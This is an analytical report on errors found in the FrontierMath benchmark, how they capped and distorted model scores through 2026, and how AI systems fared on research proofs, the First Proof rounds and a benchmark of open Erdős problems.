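A problem can have an error in its wording, in the answer on file or in the program that compares a model's answer with it. The change log for v2 doesn't give the number of errors of each kind. Wording errors can get past experts, as one did in Olli Järviniemi's number theory problem, a public sample in which David Matolcsi found a formula that made no sense.

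The problem asks, roughly, for what share of all primes the order of 2 is larger than the order of 3. The order of a number modulo a prime is the smallest positive exponent for which the number's power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by that prime. For example, the first three powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7, so the order of 2 modulo 7 is 3. The order of 3 modulo 7 is 6.

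The problem approaches this share in stages, using an approximate order that depends on a cutoff x. For a prime p, the approximate order takes its prime factors up to x from the true order and the larger ones from p − 1. S_x is the set of primes at which the approximate order of 2 is larger than that of 3, and d_x is the share of all primes that belong to S_x. The solver must find the limit of d_x as x grows.

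There are infinitely many primes, so the share of them in S_x is usually defined as the limit of the fraction of primes up to y that belong to S_x, as y goes to infinity and x stays fixed. The printed formula instead divided the size of S_x by the number of primes up to x, but S_x is probably infinite, as Matolcsi pointed out in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

Trying to repair the formula by counting only the members of S_x up to x would make the definition of the approximate order pointless. If p is no larger than x, every prime factor of p − 1 is below the cutoff, so the approximate order equals the true order. Matolcsi could not work out what the author meant until he asked him.

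This error may not have lowered any model's score, because models seem to have guessed what Järviniemi meant. Other errors, such as the slip in the sample problem about four matrices and the misprint in a third public problem, cause solvers who read carefully to be marked wrong. Several models answered that third problem as printed.

Epoch AI found two more errors in January 2026, both in Tier 4. One was in the marking program. When Epoch AI marked the old answers again, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 each gained a point. The other was in the wording of a problem. Epoch AI corrected it and gave the new version to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, but only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

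### Why the reviewers missed so many

Specialists readily infer what a colleague means, which helps them read mathematics but makes them worse at catching misprints. If they also have the author's solution, they can easily interpret the problem to fit it. Checking a problem without the solution would be safer but slower, since even an expert may need hours to solve one. Matolcsi was reluctant to blame the authors because he knew from setting competition problems how easily such mistakes happen.

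Keeping the problems private made errors harder to catch. Thousands of people may work through a published competition problem, and some will complain if the answer is wrong, but hardly anyone outside the project saw the private problems. Publication doesn't guarantee that errors are caught quickly, though, since Järviniemi's formula was online for four months before anyone reported the error.

Early models were of little use for finding errors because they failed nearly everything. Suppose a share f of the problems is faulty, a model solves a share s of the sound ones, and its answer never matches the one on file for a faulty problem. When its answer doesn't match, the chance that the problem is faulty is

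f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

If 42% of problems contain errors and a model solves 2% of the sound ones, a mismatch between its answer and the recorded one raises the probability that the problem is flawed only from 42% to 42.5%. For a model that solves 90% of sound problems, the probability rises to 88%. Agreement between models is even stronger evidence. Most FrontierMath answers are too long to guess, so if two models independently reach the same twelve-digit number and the recorded answer differs, the recorded answer is probably wrong or the question can be read in more than one way.

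This would explain why an AI-assisted audit found so many errors in 2026 that reviewers had missed in 2024. An AI system can also read every problem and solution line by line, which would take human specialists months. Epoch AI has since begun auditing other benchmarks. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had launched Benchmark Reviews, a project meant to be a consistent source of information on the quality of AI benchmarks.

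### The ceiling on v1

Most faults lower a score, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. The opposite can happen too. If the author made a tempting mistake, a model that makes the same mistake earns a point. Both effects fit into one formula:

score on v1 = (1 − f) × s + f × g,

where g is the share of faulty problems on which the model's answer happens to match the one on file. If g is zero, even a perfect mathematician can score no more than 1 − f.

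For the private problems in Tiers 1–3, that ceiling would have been about 56% if all 128 faulty problems were among the 290 private ones, leaving 162 sound. The true ceiling must have been a little higher, because models had between them solved 165 private problems by October 2025. If only 162 were sound, at least three of those solved must have been faulty, so some faults did not always prevent a model from getting the point.

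The table below shows how v1 scores would look if none of the solved problems had been faulty. The last column is an upper limit:

| Result on v1, Tiers 1–3 | Problems solved | Share of all 290 | Share of the 162 sound ones, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | 85 | 29% | 52% |
| GPT-5, at least once in 32 runs | 134 | 46% | 83% |
| Best model at the end of 2025 | 118 | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 145 | 50% | 90% |

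GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% looked like the halfway mark, but the model may have been close to the highest score v1 allowed.

### What limited the models of October 2025

The ceiling also affects the study in which Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the base set 32 times. Earlier experiments on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the attempts would add the same number of points, and a model would solve everything given enough attempts. Epoch AI wanted to know whether FrontierMath was already close to saturation.

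GPT-5's gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank by about a point each time, from 5.4 points at the first doubling to 1.5 at the fifth. Epoch AI therefore expected another half a point from going to 64 runs and nothing more, which put GPT-5's limit below 50%. ChatGPT Agent's gains shrank at a similar rate, from 6.9 points to 4.0 over four doublings, which left perhaps 6 more points to gain.

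Existing models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI put their combined limit at 70%. It set aside another 10% for faulty problems, a figure it considered cautious. The remaining 20%, or 58 problems, were probably too hard for the models of the time.

The audit found errors in 128 problems, more than four times the 29 that Epoch AI had allowed for. That is also well above the 87 problems beyond the 70% limit, of which 58 were supposedly too hard and 29 supposedly faulty. In principle, all 87 could have been faulty and none simply too hard.

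The totals don't show which problems were faulty, so how much of the limit came from errors can only be estimated. In October 2025, 125 private problems had not been solved by any model. If faults had no effect on whether a model could earn the point, about 44% of these, or 55, would have been faulty. Faults do make it harder to earn the point, so errors probably account for more than 55 of the unsolved problems and could account for all 125.

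The same reasoning weakens Epoch AI's check on its limit, in which GPT-5 made 100 more attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems and solved none. Extra attempts don't help when the answer on file is wrong. If at least 44% of the unsolved problems were faulty, four or five of the ten probably were too, and the chance that all ten were sound is about 0.3%.

GPT-5 did have limits, since it solved only 85 problems per run when about 162 were sound. But the flattening of its curve is poor evidence of where those limits were, because a problem that is too hard and a problem with a wrong answer on file both add nothing to the total, however many times the model is run. Running GPT-5 another 32 times on v2 would help to distinguish these two causes.

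### GPT-5.5 Pro before and after the corrections

Correcting the problems raised GPT-5.5 Pro's Tier 4 score from 39.6% on v1 to 78% on v2. Training cannot explain the increase, because both scores are for the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April, seven weeks before v2 came out.

On v1 the model solved 19 of 48 private problems, and on v2 it solved 32 of 41. The corrections explain the most if the model had solved none of the faulty problems on v1 and solved every corrected one on v2:

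| Step | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score on v1 | 19 of 48 | 39.6% |
| Take out the seven removed problems | 19 of 41 | 46.3% |
| Add a point for each of the 12 corrected problems | 31 of 41 | 75.6% |
| Score on v2 | 32 of 41 | 78.0% |

The removals can account for almost 7 points and the corrections for about 29. Together they cover only 36 of the 38 points, so GPT-5.5 Pro must have solved at least one problem on v2 that it had missed on v1 and that Epoch AI had not changed.

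A more moderate assumption is that the model solves corrected problems at the same rate as sound ones. If all 19 of its correct answers on v1 were to sound problems, it solved 19 of 29, or 66%. At that rate it would solve about eight of the 12 corrected problems, for a total of 27 out of 41, also 66%. That would account for about two thirds of the jump and leave five correct answers unexplained.

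Some of those five may be due to chance, since a model can easily solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next, as GPT-5 Pro did on Tier 4. Different test settings may also have contributed. Chance is unlikely to explain all five, because the ordinary GPT-5.5 did almost as well. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5's v2 score as about 75%, or 31 problems, on Epoch AI's standard scaffold with the highest reasoning effort.

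The corrected problems may also have been easier for AI than the rest. If an AI reviewer finds wrong answers by solving the problems itself, it will mostly find them in problems that AI can solve. Strong models would then score well on the corrected problems, and GPT-5.5 Pro might well solve 11 or 12 of the 12. This bias would be smaller if the reviewer mainly checked the problem writers' solutions for mistakes.

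By September 2026, at least one model had solved every private problem left in Tier 4. This is good evidence that the answers now on file are correct, since a model is unlikely to reach the same long number as the problem's author by chance. The answers to the unsolved problems in Tiers 1–3 have not been confirmed in this way.

### Rankings and memorised answers

Scores rose across the board on v2, but Epoch AI found that the order of the models was similar. An error in the answer key takes the same point from every model that solves the problem, so it does little to change their ranking, but it makes the differences between them look smaller. Suppose errors cap the possible score at 56%. A model that solves 80% of the sound problems then scores 45%, and one that solves 70% scores 39%. The ten-point lead shrinks to six points, which is much easier to mistake for luck.

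The faulty problems also provide an unplanned test for memorisation. A model that had memorised OpenAI's copies of the v1 solutions would have repeated the wrong ones, gaining points on v1 that it would lose on v2. Instead, GPT-5.5 Pro's Tier 4 score almost doubled from v1 to v2, which is hard to reconcile with large-scale memorisation of the old answers. This test would not detect a few memorised solutions.

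The errors complicate one comparison from v1, in which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 30 percentage points higher on the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI than on the other 28. If 15 of the 19 faulty problems were among those 28, and the model solved none of the faulty ones, it solved 11 of the 16 sound withheld problems (69%) and 7 of the 13 other sound problems (54%), which would halve the gap to 15 points. If the faults were spread evenly across the two groups, the gap on the sound problems would be wider than 30 points.

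### Overstated difficulty or earlier progress

Judging by the audit, FrontierMath's Tier 4 looked harder than it was in the spring of 2026, because many of its unsolved problems had wrong answers on file. In March, Epoch AI counted 20 private problems that some model had solved, which left 28 that apparently none could. Up to 19 of those 28 were faulty, so as few as nine sound problems may have remained unsolved by AI.

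The errors make little difference to the launch scores. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a score of 2% on the whole set corresponds to at most 3.4% on the other 58%. The 2024 models therefore failed almost all of the sound problems too. Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers were judging the questions, not the answers on file, so errors in the answers don't affect what they said about the difficulty.

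AI was also better at these problems, and earlier, than the v1 scores showed. The clearest case is GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale in April, when its official Tier 4 score was 40%. The same model scored 78% in June. The evidence for earlier months is indirect, but GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50% on the base set in March, may have solved up to 90% of the sound problems.

These conclusions are compatible, but the second matters more for judging the pace of progress. Much of the jump in scores in June 2026 reflected abilities that models already had. If those gains are spread over the preceding months, scores rose more steadily and began to approach the maximum sooner.

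The corrections alone don't explain the progress. The Decoder compared Claude Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 with the under 10% that Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 scored in early 2026, and concluded that Anthropic's models were getting dramatically better at mathematics. The older score comes from v1, where under 10% means at most four of the 48 problems. Even if Opus 4.5 had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have reached only 16 of 41, or 39%, which is less than half of Fable 5's score.

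The ceiling did mislead people who used v1 scores to make forecasts. Epoch AI projected a score of 70% by mid-2026 on a base set with errors in more than 40% of its problems. When Manifold traders put the chance of a model scoring 80% that year at less than even, the best score available to them was 50%, and even a flawless model might not have scored much higher on v1.

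## Whether high scores carried over to proofs and unsolved problems

Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, but research mathematicians have to write proofs, often without knowing whether the statement is true. AI systems have also attempted this since mid-2025. The table lists the main results alongside the best FrontierMath scores published at the time.

| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Result elsewhere |
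|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | under 25% | 6% | Gold-medal scores at the Olympiad |
| February 2026 | 41% | 31% | Two of ten research lemmas |
| March 2026 | 50% | 38% | First solution in Epoch AI's collection of open problems |
| May 2026 | 50% | 40% | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture |
| Early June 2026 | 50% | 40% | Seven of ten research problems, by four systems combined |
| 12 June 2026 | *v2 replaces v1* | *v2 replaces v1* | |
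| July 2026 | about 87% | 88% | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| September 2026 | about 94% | 98% | 3% on 68 hard Erdős problems |
| October 2026 | about 94% | 98% | Nine of ten research problems, and 372 results on open problems |

### Olympiad proofs

In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limits.

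David Matolcsi had asked for this kind of evidence in March, after finding that o3-mini was weak at proofs. Stronger models could write proofs within four months.

FrontierMath scores lagged behind the Olympiad results. IMO problems need only school mathematics, while most of FrontierMath's base set needs university mathematics. Faulty problems in the base set lowered the scores further.

### Research lemmas with known proofs

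In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published a test of ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger results) from their own unpublished work. Their paper, *First Proof*, objected that most mathematics benchmarks use contest questions, which do not reflect creative research. The test covered only the last stage of research, when a mathematician has chosen a question and needs a proof.

When the organisers tested public models, the models produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had expected two or three correct proofs from public models. OpenAI ran an unreleased model for a week, with feedback from mathematicians, and thought six of its ten proofs were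 probably correct. Others soon pointed to possible holes in at least one.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round, held in June under tighter rules. The organisers ran every system themselves, allowed no human help and gave each system 24 hours for ten problems. Two or three expert referees then read each proof without knowing which system had written it. A third round followed in October.

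OpenAI's models took part directly, and a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built ProofCouncil, a scaffold that calls them many times and also consults other companies' models:

| Round | OpenAI's model alone | ProofCouncil | Tier 4 score of OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro: at most 2 of 10 | – | 31% (v1) |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 | 40% (v1), 78% (v2) |
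| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 7 | 9 | 98% (v2) |

The June totals are uncertain because some proofs were borderline between needing minor and major revisions, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Scores on the two tests rose together, but ten problems is a small sample. If the chance of success had been the same in February and October, a gap as wide as two against seven would still occur about 7% of the time. The rounds also differed in difficulty. Before the June round, the problems' authors tested their problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of these models solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes. This screening, like Epoch AI's filter for Tier 4, probably lowered the scores of similar models.

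A better scaffold made a large difference but cost much more. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the system's June costs at about $350 a problem, against $12 for GPT-5.5 Pro alone. By October both approaches cost less. First Proof (2026) reports that ten problems cost $1,888 with ProofCouncil and $36 with GPT-6 Astra, or about $189 and $3.60 each.

Not every new system did well in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists three correct proofs for a scaffold around Claude Opus 5.5, which declined to answer five of the problems. Declining made sense when a proof was likely to be wrong, because the organisers had begun to deduct points for wrong proofs. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

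The June referees saw some of the same habits mathematicians had found in o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath. The systems did best when a problem resembled one in the literature. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published, and two of the three reused his labels without citing the paper. The systems also tended to write out routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones. But one system solved a problem on random differential equations with an argument that differed from the problem authors' and impressed the referees.

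### Unsolved problems

Epoch AI started its own collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in January 2026. Each of the first 14 problems asked for something that nobody had found but that a program could check. One asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly check a proposed polynomial, but no known search method can find one.

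Epoch AI first tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which could generally solve easier variants with known solutions but sometimes gave up on the unsolved problems after recognising them as open. An AI system produced the first solution in March, when the record on FrontierMath's base set was 50%. By August the collection had grown to 50 problems. It has no score comparable to FrontierMath's, because Epoch AI removes each problem once it is solved and estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

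On 20 May, OpenAI announced a much more important result. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that the model was general-purpose. It also recalls the backlash of October 2025, when OpenAI staff had celebrated GPT-5's "solutions" to Erdős problems, which turned out to come from existing papers.

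The unit distance result was new. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, wrote in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary* that it applied deep results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to combinatorics. He still considered it a new combination of existing ideas, like everything AI had done in mathematics up to then.

On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5, which had already scored 88% on Tier 4, with finding it. The conjecture says that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is a nonzero constant.

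OpenAI followed on 1 August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Each result solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

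In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a report that two public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, also solved at least one of the ten problems, proving in their ordinary chat interfaces that nonsofic groups exist. Knowing that a problem has a solution is a considerable hint, but nobody seems to have given the models the argument.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers with 372 groups of results. Yang-Hui He says the day became known as the "Mathpocalypse" and shocked even the firmest sceptics. A colleague who had always calmly answered his enthusiasm for AI with counterexamples told him that he had chosen a good time to retire.

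### Tao's objections to announced successes

Terence Tao had explained why such announcements are hard to interpret. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) complains that most of the evidence does not come from controlled conditions. "Successes are announced and failures are not," he wrote. Companies often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computation they used and how much people helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

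If one company tries 1,000 problems and solves ten, and another tries only those ten and solves them all, both can announce the same ten successes, though the first company's model is far less reliable. Tao still assumes for most of his essay that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of research-level tasks, and asks what mathematicians should value then.

The one set of results he singled out as better evidence was First Proof's June round. (He was not a neutral observer of that round, since he helped to lead a UCLA team that entered it.)

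OpenAI's October release met some of his objections. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model made substantial progress on about 9% of them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) adds that a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt, so humans gave little guidance. But OpenAI chose the problems and ran the test itself, on a model that nobody else could use.

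### 68 Erdős problems under fixed conditions

Epoch AI and Bloom built a benchmark to answer Tao's objections. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 unsolved problems on his website. Each had to be a problem whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

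He was selective because Erdős problems vary widely. Many that AI had solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular. He estimated that before the benchmark began, AI had solved only three to five of the calibre he selected.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean. The model has no human help or internet access, but it can use Python, an algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

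Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first scores on 1 September. They look very different from the same models' scores on Tier 4:

| Model | Tier 4 (v2) | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0% |

Astra's 3% is two problems. Two against zero could easily be luck in a single run, but Epoch AI also made extra attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. These do not count towards the score:

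| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets with distinct subset sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: nearly bipartite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: the Erdős–Sós conjecture | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates in graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

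Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every run. The other four models tried each problem once and failed both, which would be very unlikely if they were nearly as reliable as Astra on them. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence of Astra's lead than the score.

Spending more led to more solutions, but at a higher average cost. The benchmark run cost about $10,000 per problem solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or about $44,000 each. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none of them.

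### Two of the solutions

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It is about sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two have this property. For example, the 16 subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the sums 0 to 15. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 has it too, and its largest member is 7 rather than 8.

Erdős conjectured that the largest number N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which N was only about 22% of 2ⁿ, but nobody knew whether the percentage could keep falling. Astra proved that it can. For any ε > 0, however small, there are sets with

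N ≤ ε × 2ⁿ.

The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, as long as k is at most n.

Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. List the n points in some order and count how many of the others share an edge with the first. If the graph has m edges, the total over all n! possible orders is 2m(n − 1)!, because each edge contributes once for each of its two ends. An argument by induction shows that if the graph lacks some tree with k points, the total can be at most (k − 2)n!. So

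2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain every such tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. A problem can evidently stay open for 64 years and still have an elementary solution, so its age does not reliably indicate how hard it is for AI. Adamczewski and Bloom consider the solution to problem 571 the hardest of the five and expect that mathematicians will take some time to understand it.

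### From 98% to 3%

Unlike Tier 4, FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs instead of answers, theproofs have to be in Lean, and nobody had solved the problems. First Proof helps separate the effects of these differences because it requires proofs too, but in ordinary prose and for statements that somebody has already proved.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, 70% in First Proof's October round and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. Having to write a proof may explain some of the drop, but most of it comes between First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős, which uses unsolved problems and Lean. A small budget cannot be the main reason for the drop, since Astra could spend $300 on each Erdős problem and spent less than $4 a problem on First Proof.

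Writing proofs in Lean adds a lot of work. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result is 18 pages long in prose, while a later Lean version has 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra work was deriving from scratch a known theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument for an Erdős problem and still use up its $300 before finishing the formal version.

But Lean does not explain most of the failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every problem that anyone has solved, with or without AI. By 29 October the list had 17 entries, many of them from OpenAI's release that month. The other 51 problems still had no known solution of any kind, so skill at translating proofs into Lean would not have been enough to solve them.

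The problems differ mainly in difficulty. Anyone who wrote a Tier 4 problem had to be able to solve it, typically after a few weeks of research. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty, and most of his problems had gone unsolved for decades despite attempts by many specialists.

On 1 September Epoch AI described AI breakthroughs on unsolved problems as "real but still fairly uncommon". Within two months the number of solved problems had risen from five to 17. That total combines results from different systems with different budgets, so it is not a single model's score.

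### Whether the scores led or lagged

In January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro held the Tier 4 record of 31%, Litt did not think models had solved problems requiring creativity. By the summer, in his comments for Epoch AI's editorial board, he thought they were "starting to do genuinely interesting new mathematics". He expected AI to solve a spate of easier open problems and then slow down. He warned that it would be clear only in hindsight whether a solution came from a new idea or just more computation.

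FrontierMath scores also rose sharply between those two assessments, but the first open-problem results would have been hard to predict from them. The March solution and the unit distance result both came while the base-set record was 50%, so AI was solving open problems before it could reliably solve the problems in the base set.

This apparent lag has two explanations. First, errors in v1 made the models look weaker than they were, and the unit distance result came from an unreleased model that may have scored well above the public record. Second, a score is an average, and a model with a low average can still solve many problems if it attempts enough of them. For example, a model that solves 3% of hard open problems will solve about 120 out of 4,000.

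The scores rose before most mathematicians' opinions of AI did. In early May, when the lecturer behind *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) began preparing a talk for the July congress, it still seemed necessary to include slides to convince colleagues that language models could sometimes be useful. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was mainly useful for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

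The view that FrontierMath scores indicated little about mathematical ability is therefore only partly right. OpenAI's models improved at research proofs as their Tier 4 scores rose, and the model with the highest Tier 4 score was the only one to solve any of Bloom's problems in the benchmark run. This suggests that FrontierMath rewarded more than calculation and good guesses. But Matolcsi was right that a percentage did not show what else a model could do. No one could have predicted from Astra's 98% that it would solve 70% of one set of research problems and 3% of another.

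None of these tests requires a model to choose the question. Litt has written that, in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Abouzaid and colleagues have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures. Tao says that a proof contributes little until other mathematicians understand and use it.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that comes closer to testing whether AI can build a theory. He would give a theorem prover the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, withhold all outside data and theory, and have it decide whether the conjecture is true. Mathematicians proved the conjecture in the 1970s using deep ideas from geometry.
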